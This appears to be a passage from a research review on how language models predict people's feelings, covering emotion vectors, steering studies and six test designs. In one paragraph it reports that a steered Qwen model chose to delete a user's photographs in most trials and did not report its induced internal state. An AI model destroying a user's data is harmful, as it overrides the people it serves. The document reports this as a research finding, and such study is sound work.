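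Changing the representation therefore changed the emotion the model predicted for a person, mostly as appraisal theory would suggest. The researchers never changed the description of the event, so this result is hard to explain if the model only repeats familiar pairings of events and emotion words.

The appraisal steering doesn't prove that the model normally infers emotions from appraisals. Tak and colleagues point out that the two might only be correlated inside the model, or that emotions might influence appraisals instead. The steering was also tested on just one very small model, using events it had already classified correctly, and the model's mistakes might come from a different process.

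### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

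The emotion vectors also responded to situations that didn't name an emotion, such as a user's daughter taking her first steps. To check that the vectors weren't just responding to particular words, the researchers varied only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Simple word associations are unlikely to explain this, because a model has to know something about the drug to tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

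The researchers also asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating based on those choices. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These experiments changed Claude's own stated preferences, so they don't show that steering would change the emotion Claude predicts for someone else.

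According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's in a conversation. The representations for the present speaker overlapped with those from stories about fictional characters. Claude therefore seems to use some of the same concepts for different people's emotions, as a general theory of emotion would require.

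### What a representation of pain implies

Research shows that a model can represent a lot about pain without its representation resembling human pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found that their pain direction distinguished painful injuries from injuries that the text said were painless, so it tracked more than bodily damage. But when they steered models with it, the models wrote about worthlessness and failure instead of physical pain.

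This result may partly come from how the researchers found the direction. They averaged five kinds of pain, only one of them physical, and subtracted controls that included painless bodily sensations, which would naturally leave something closer to emotional pain. The result therefore doesn't show that models know little about physical pain, though it might seem to fit the weak results for bodily features of words.

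In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the pain direction to three of the same kinds of open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness in the models' activations with 98% to 100% accuracy. The pain direction also affected Qwen2.5-32B's behaviour. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time with the pain direction and at most 29% of the time with the sadness direction.

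A model can therefore represent pain, and behave differently because of that representation, without reporting it, so a model's denial is poor evidence that the representation is absent. The experiment doesn't show that the model was in pain, because the probe detected only the direction Ferrara had added.

### Representing an emotion without feeling it

This evidence supports a learned theory of emotion better than the other two explanations for good scores. Changing an appraisal inside a model can change the emotion it predicts, and Claude's emotion vectors respond to changes in a situation's meaning even when the words barely change. Familiar pairings alone don't explain these results well.

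Any program that predicts feelings accurately must calculate something that varies with those feelings, or its answers couldn't vary with them. POPS, the program that predicts pain after surgery, must calculate something that is higher for patients it expects to be in more pain, and nobody concludes from this that POPS is in pain. Finding such a quantity in a language model shows how the model makes its predictions, but we should expect to find one whether or not the model feels anything, so the evidence doesn't favour experiential knowledge.

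Models also represent many states that they have no obvious way of being in. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their method could probably find representations of hunger and physical soreness too, and they don't claim that emotions are special. Their emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including a fictional character's, and don't on their own track one individual's emotional state. Activity in the "afraid" vector therefore isn't enough to show that Claude is afraid, since the vector would also be active when Claude read a frightening story.

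The vectors also change what Claude chooses, much as emotions change what people choose, so someone could argue that they do more than represent emotions. Some philosophers think a state with enough of the causes and effects of fear would be fear. Even on that view, a few changes in preferences are far too little to show that the vectors have enough of those causes and effects. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and say they don't imply any subjective experience.

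## Test designs that could separate experiential knowledge from description fluency

A model could predict a feeling correctly by using experiential knowledge, a learned theory of emotion, or familiar pairings of events with emotion words. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where they lead to different answers. Six test designs could provide such cases, and researchers have already carried out parts of several.

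### New flavours and heat patterns

A model's training data can't include descriptions of an experience that didn't exist when training ended. Researchers could therefore mix a new drink, or program a heating plate to warm and cool the hand in a new sequence, and have people rate the experience. The model would get a physical description, such as the ingredients or the temperature at each second, and predict the average rating.

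A model that only repeats familiar pairings should do little better than guessing if the stimulus is unlike anything people have described. A learned theory would be more useful. If a model had learned from psychology papers how much the worst moment and the end of a pain affect people's memory of it, it could predict how they would remember a new heat sequence. Experiential knowledge could help too, as when a cook imagines how smoke and vanilla would taste together. But the cook might have no idea about a flavour unlike any she knows, as in Paul's example of the durian, so a poor score would not rule out experiential knowledge of other flavours.

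The main confound is that few stimuli are completely new. A drink made from mango and chilli resembles many that people have reviewed, and a model could combine those reviews to predict reactions to it. Researchers could check for this by testing a range of stimuli, from slightly unusual to very strange, and comparing the model with people who read the same descriptions but tasted nothing.

The closest existing tests are about food. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) gave models the ingredients and nutrition facts of two plant-based meats and asked which would rank higher in a blind tasting by 100 people. The 495 comparisons covered qualities such as juiciness, saltiness and overall satisfaction.

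*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) covers 215 plant-based meat and dairy products, each rated by at least 100 people. The task was to predict which of two products people had found more similar to the animal version. The systems tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, programs trained on the ratings of the other products, and combinations of the two. The best system was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thomas and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at 82.5%, based on how well different halves of the panel agreed.

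The typical taster's own ratings matched the panel's order 65.0% of the time. The program therefore agreed with the panel about as well as a typical taster did, without having tasted either product. This is less surprising given that the tasters were reporting their own impressions rather than predicting the average, and that they disagreed a great deal (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.077). But it shows that having an experience doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how other people rate it.

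*TasteBench* doesn't reliably test models on new stimuli, because its ratings come from industry reports published in 2025 and 2026, and public awards name the best products. The benchmark leaves out brand names, but a model might recognise a product from its ingredients. Similarity to beef or cheese also isn't the same as enjoyment, although it contributes to it. Ratings of another 134 products should be complete by the end of 2026. Researchers could run a better test by recording models' predictions before those ratings come out.

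### Cases where descriptions and reports differ

What people commonly say about an experience sometimes differs from what people report while having it. Researchers could collect both for the same event and see which is closer to a model's prediction.

Suppose people expect new care home residents to rate their mood 3 out of 10, and most writing about care homes gives the same impression, but the residents actually rate it 6. Asked to predict the rating, a model that repeats familiar pairings of situations and feelings should answer about 3. Someone who remembered moving into a care home might answer 6. A model that uses a learned theory could give either answer, depending on whether the theory includes how people adapt to a change they had dreaded.

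An answer of 3 would therefore be weak evidence against experiential knowledge, but an answer of 6 would not be good evidence for it. The evidence from a 3 would be weak because people who have had a feeling can misjudge it later, as research on hot-cold empathy gaps shows.

The main confound is that a model may have read the real reports as well as the common descriptions. If gerontologists have published surveys of residents' moods, a model could answer 6 by repeating their results. The best test cases would be differences between reports and descriptions that nobody had published when the model's training ended.

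Marks and Vollberg's study of gambling wins and losses comes close to such a test. Most of the models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, perhaps because people write more positively than they feel. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the gamble with rises and falls in a share price. In the two models tested with a separate prompt for each outcome, all 30 simulated participants per model rated gains as more intense.

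The researchers suggest testing that explanation by checking whether the balance of positive and negative language in a model's training text matches the imbalance in its ratings, which would require access to that text. Someone would also have to repeat the study with predictions of people's feelings, because the models rated their own.

### Readers with and without the experience

A more direct way to measure the value of an experience is to compare people who have had it with people who have not. For example, patients could write a description of their kidney stones that includes no pain score, and rate their pain separately. Readers who have had kidney stones, readers who have not, and a model would then estimate each patient's rating from the same text.

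The score for each group could be the correlation between its estimates and the patients' ratings. The model's position between the two groups of readers is

gap closed = (M − I) / (E − I)

where M is the model's score, I is the inexperienced readers' score and E is the experienced readers' score. With invented scores of 0.40 for inexperienced readers, 0.60 for experienced readers and 0.55 for the model, the model closes (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 75% of the gap.

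Closing three-quarters of the gap would not show that the model has three-quarters of the knowledge that comes from having a kidney stone, and even closing all of it would not show that the model had felt one, or anything like it. Many people who have had kidney stones have written about them, and the model was trained on their accounts. If experienced readers do better because they know that the pain comes in waves and makes it hard to lie still, the model could have learned those facts from the accounts. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of patients with kidney stones could also know these things without ever having had one.

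Researchers could test this explanation by adding a group of inexperienced readers who first study many accounts by patients. If those readers also closed most of the gap, the model's score would be easy to explain without appealing to experience.

The three explanations predict different but overlapping ranges of scores for the model. A model that repeats familiar pairings should score no better than inexperienced readers, who know the usual pairings too. A model with a learned theory could score anywhere from the level of inexperienced readers to above that of experienced ones. A model with experiential knowledge should score close to experienced readers, especially on details they find too obvious to write down.

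The percentage can also be misleading when the gap is small or uncertain. If the readers' true scores were 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.40 and 0.60, the same model would close 100% of the gap. If they were 0.35 and 0.65, it would close 67%. If experience made no difference, there would be no gap to measure. This could easily happen with pain, since people with congenital insensitivity to pain rated written descriptions of injuries much as other people did.

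The main confound is that readers who have had an experience may differ in other ways from readers who haven't. People who have had kidney stones, for example, may be older and have probably talked to doctors about them. Researchers can avoid this by using a new experience and choosing at random who has it. Half the readers could try a new drink or heat sequence before estimating how someone else rated it, while the other half would see only a description.

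This version would also solve the problem of written reports, because none would exist for the model to read. If the model still closed the whole gap, that would be much more surprising than with kidney stones, but a good theory of taste or heat could explain even that result.

Existing studies provide parts of this design. The research on insensitivity to pain compared people who can and can't feel pain, but did not include a language model. Sun and colleagues compared models with human observers but didn't choose the observers based on whether they had had similar experiences, so the study can't show how much that would have helped.

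### Training without first-person reports

Researchers could also remove people's reports of a feeling from a model's training text. For example, they could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without first-person reports of homesickness. They would then ask both models how homesick people would be in new situations, such as starting university abroad or moving back in with their parents.

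If ordinary models rely on familiar pairings from reports of homesickness, a model trained without those reports should do much worse on homesickness but about as well on other feelings. A model with a learned theory should do only somewhat worse on homesickness, because it could combine what it has learned about missing people, being alone and living in unfamiliar places. If models had experiential knowledge that didn't come from those reports, removing the reports should make little difference.

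The main confound is indirect evidence, which can be powerful in grammar. Researchers can remove every sentence containing a particular construction from the training text, then test whether a model can still tell correct uses from incorrect ones. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), models trained this way lost relatively little accuracy, even though they were small and had learned from little text. A model could similarly learn about homesickness from third-person novels, letters about missing home or reports of other kinds of loneliness.

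Good predictions from the model trained without reports would therefore be weak evidence for experiential knowledge. A large drop in accuracy would be more informative, because it would show that ordinary models' predictions depend on what people have written about their own homesickness.

Even then, researchers would have to check that the model had not just failed to learn the word "homesickness". They could define the word in the question, or describe the feeling without naming it.

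Removing reports of a feeling is harder than removing a grammatical construction. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used automatic rules that removed only 0.22% of sentences for one construction and 0.067% for another. The researchers then checked a random sample of the remaining text by hand. No such rule would recognise "I kept cooking my mother's soup" as a report of homesickness. Researchers would probably need a program that judged what each passage was about, and it would miss some reports.

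Work on removing dangerous or specialised knowledge suggests this is feasible, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text without medical material. Their largest models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to learn that material as well as unfiltered models did. Removing individual words or word parts worked better than removing whole documents because it did less damage to the models' other abilities. Removing single words would also be useful for feelings, since someone may mention being homesick once in a long post about something else.

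The comparison would also have to keep the amount of training equal, because otherwise the filtered model might do worse just from having less training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained its filtered and unfiltered models on 550 billion tokens each, repeating some of the filtered text to make up the difference.

It would be easier to use a model already trained on text that contains few personal reports. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, for a related experiment about consciousness. But Wikipedia has articles about emotions, and it differs from ordinary text in many other ways, so if WikiBERT did worse, it would be hard to tell why.

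### Changing an appraisal or only the wording

A much cheaper design changes the question instead of the training. Suppose Ben has been looking forward to dinner with a friend, and the friend cancels. A researcher could change one appraisal, so that Ben had been hoping for an excuse not to go. Another version could keep the facts but change the wording, so that the friend "calls off the meal" instead of "cancelling dinner".

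The table shows invented ratings of Ben's disappointment from 0 to 10.

| Version | People | Model that repeats pairings | Model with a learned theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben wanted an excuse not to go | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Same facts, different words | 7 | 4 | 7 |

This design is good at detecting simple repetition, but it can't separate experiential knowledge from a learned theory, because a model with either one should give the same answers.

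Researchers have tested the appraisal part more thoroughly than any other design. Gandhi et al. and Sun et al. changed appraisals in the text, and researchers have also used steering to change them inside a model. Most results favour a learned theory over simple repetition.

Changes in wording can still have large effects. For *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), researchers told Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to choose one of three options and get as many points as possible. They promised pleasure with one of the lower-scoring options and stated its intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating". The model often gave up points for pleasure described with a number, but mostly didn't for pleasure described in words. Perhaps the model treated the numbers as extra points. When the highest-scoring option came with pain instead, the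 model almost never chose it, however the researchers described the pain.

That test was about the model's own choices rather than people's feelings, but it shows why researchers should ask a question in several ways rather than rely on one answer. They should also ask people the same versions, because people's judgements change too. Marks and Vollberg point out, for example, that people judge options differently when they see several together instead of one at a time. A model whose answers shifted in the same way could be predicting people accurately.

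The main confound is that changing an appraisal also changes the words. "An excuse not to go" may often appear near "relieved", so a model could get the new version right without working out what Ben wanted. Researchers can estimate how much the words alone explain with static word embeddings, an older method that represents each word with the same numbers in every sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied this method to the sentences from *The Pain Axis*, which included injuries that explicitly didn't hurt. If the embeddings give the same result as a language model, that result is poor evidence that the model understood the situation.

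### Predictions that depend on the predictor's state

People's predictions of feelings depend partly on how they feel at the time, for example on whether someone has just excluded them. If a model used its own feelings to make predictions, its predictions might also change with its state.

To test this, researchers could put people in an emotional state, give a model a text meant to have the same effect, and ask both to predict how a stranger would feel about several unrelated events. If the model only follows familiar patterns of words, a sad text should make all its later answers sadder. If it applies a learned theory, its predictions should stay the same, because nothing about the stranger has changed. If it uses its own feelings the way people do, its predictions should change only for some events, as in the study of exclusion, where being left out raised people's ratings of a missed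 party but not of frightening events.

A June 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* covers part of this design. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues used prompts to induce seven states, such as sadness, anger and stress, in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Mimic Human Emotions And Calm Down With Mindfulness, Study Reveals* (2026) describes some of the prompts, which mentioned things like spoiled food for disgust and simulated job interviews and mental arithmetic for stress.

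The models then rated their own emotions, and their ratings rose for the state the prompt was meant to induce. After the sadness prompt, a model also completed sentences more negatively, as people with depression tend to do. A written breathing exercise, with the same instructions psychologists give people, lowered the ratings again.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon commenting as an outside expert, praised the study for including a neutral condition, which lowered the ratings much less than the breathing exercise did. But he pointed out that ratings of sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels, that each condition had only five runs, and that the researchers had tested for negative sentence completions in only one model. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language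 models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's ratings of its own anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered them, though not to their starting level.

These experiments show that emotional text can change what a model writes next. They don't show whether it changes a model's predictions of other people's feelings, because the models only rated themselves and completed sentences. Researchers could extend the *Lancet Digital Health* study by asking the models to predict strangers' feelings after each prompt, and asking people the same questions after a similar experience.

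The main confound would be role-play. A model that reads a sad story and then answers sadly may be continuing the story, or may have recognised a standard psychology experiment. In Nautilus's *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?*, Wekenborg said this could have happened in her study, but that nobody knows.

One test for role-play would be to tell both people and models to ignore the story and predict as accurately as possible. People often can't set a mood aside on request, whereas a model playing a role might stop immediately. But a model could also keep giving sad answers because it has learned from novels and psychology papers that moods persist.

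### The gaming problem

The role-play confound is one case of a broader difficulty in judging feelings from behaviour, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem in an essay carried by YFile (2023), a York University news site. A system that has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings can reproduce the behaviour that normally shows that someone has feelings, even if nobody intends to deceive.

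One of their examples is a robotic patient at Imperial College London, which doctors can use to practise examining people. When a trainee presses too hard, the robot's face shows pain. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot only measures pressure and matches it to an expression that its designers copied from people. We therefore can't tell from its grimace whether it is in pain.

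The same reasoning can be written with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if it feels pain) / P(behaviour if it doesn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of animals that feel pain would nurse a wound, compared with 10% of animals that don't feel pain. Seeing an animal nurse a wound would then multiply the odds that it feels pain by 8, the ratio of the two percentages. Now suppose that a chatbot trained on human writing would describe pain convincingly 95% of the time, whether or not it felt any. The ratio would be 1, so a convincing description should leave the odds that the chatbot feels pain unchanged.

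In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch gives a similar reason for treating animals differently from language models. A mouse doesn't know what people find persuasive, so if it behaves as though it has feelings, the best explanation is probably that it does. A language model's training data may contain everything it needs to be persuasive.

Models' statements about themselves are particularly weak evidence. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) shows how much these statements depend on the prompt. When researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to focus on its own processing, it described "a faint hum of cognitive activity", but under another prompt it said it had no direct subjective experience. Neither answer is reliable, because models' training includes both people's descriptions of experience and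 standard denials of consciousness.

One response is to test a system that has never learned how people talk about experience. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner proposed this as a test of consciousness, as David Chalmers explains in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). If such a system described features of consciousness convincingly, that would be some evidence that it was conscious. Training a model without reports of homesickness applies the same idea to a single feeling, and it has the same problem of indirect evidence.

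Andrews and Birch suggest examining a system's computations instead of its behaviour, to look for features it couldn't have copied from people. They think researchers don't yet know which features to look for, because the main theories of consciousness come from studying humans. Octopuses, crabs and vertebrates may have evolved feelings separately, so features they share might be essential to having feelings.

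### What behavioural tests can show

Behavioural tests can show which information a model's predictions depend on. If a story says Ben's dinner was cancelled, and the model's answer changes when Ben wanted to avoid the dinner, its prediction depends on what he wanted. A model that consistently gets new stories like this right must be doing more than connecting cancelled dinners with disappointment. Researchers can also remove reports of homesickness from a model's training. If its accuracy falls, its predictions depended on those reports.

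These tests can't show that a model knows what a feeling is like, because a model with a good enough theory of feelings would give the same answers as one that had felt them. A bad score can't rule out experiential knowledge either, since people often misjudge feelings they have had.

We rely partly on other people's behaviour to know that they have feelings, but we also have evidence about people that we don't have about language models. Other people have brains and bodies similar to our own, and babies cry when they are hurt long before they have learned how anyone describes pain.

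For many uses, though, only accuracy matters. A company developing a plant-based burger may want to know which of 50 recipes people will like. According to Thomas and colleagues, testing food with a panel costs from about $2,100 for 20 people at a university to $85,000 for a large consumer test. If a model can reliably pick the best few recipes for the panel to try, the company doesn't need it to know what a burger tastes like. Similarly, Wekenborg considers the change in the models' output the important result of her study.

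This is a good reply as long as someone has measured the accuracy for the people and situations in question. When nobody has, it helps to know why a model scored well elsewhere. A model that repeats familiar pairings will probably fail on unusual cases like Ben's, while a model with a theory learned from text will probably fail where people's writing is misleading or leaves something out. Accuracy also doesn't help answer whether a model itself could suffer.

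### The six designs compared

| Design | Familiar pairings predict | Learned theory predicts | Experiential knowledge predicts | Main confound | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stimuli | Close to guessing | Good scores where known rules apply | Good scores if the model knows similar sensations | Similar stimuli in the training text | Partly, with food (Thomas and colleagues) |
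| Descriptions and reports differ | The common description | Either, depending on what the model has read | Closer to the reports | Published reports in the training text | Partly, with wins and losses (Marks and Vollberg) |
| Readers with and without the experience | No better than inexperienced readers | Anywhere from inexperienced readers' level to above experienced readers' | Close to experienced readers | Other differences between the readers | Parts only (Sun and colleagues compared observers with models) |
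| Training without first-person reports | A large drop in accuracy | A smaller drop | Little change, if the knowledge has another source | Indirect evidence | The method exists for grammar and medicine |
| One appraisal or only the wording | Answers follow the words | Answers follow the appraisal | The same as a learned theory | Changing an appraisal also changes the words | Yes, for appraisals (Gandhi and colleagues; Sun and colleagues) |
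| State dependence | All answers shift with the mood of the text | No change | Predictions of related feelings shift | Role-play | Partly, with models' ratings of themselves (Ben-Zion and colleagues; Wekenborg and colleagues) |
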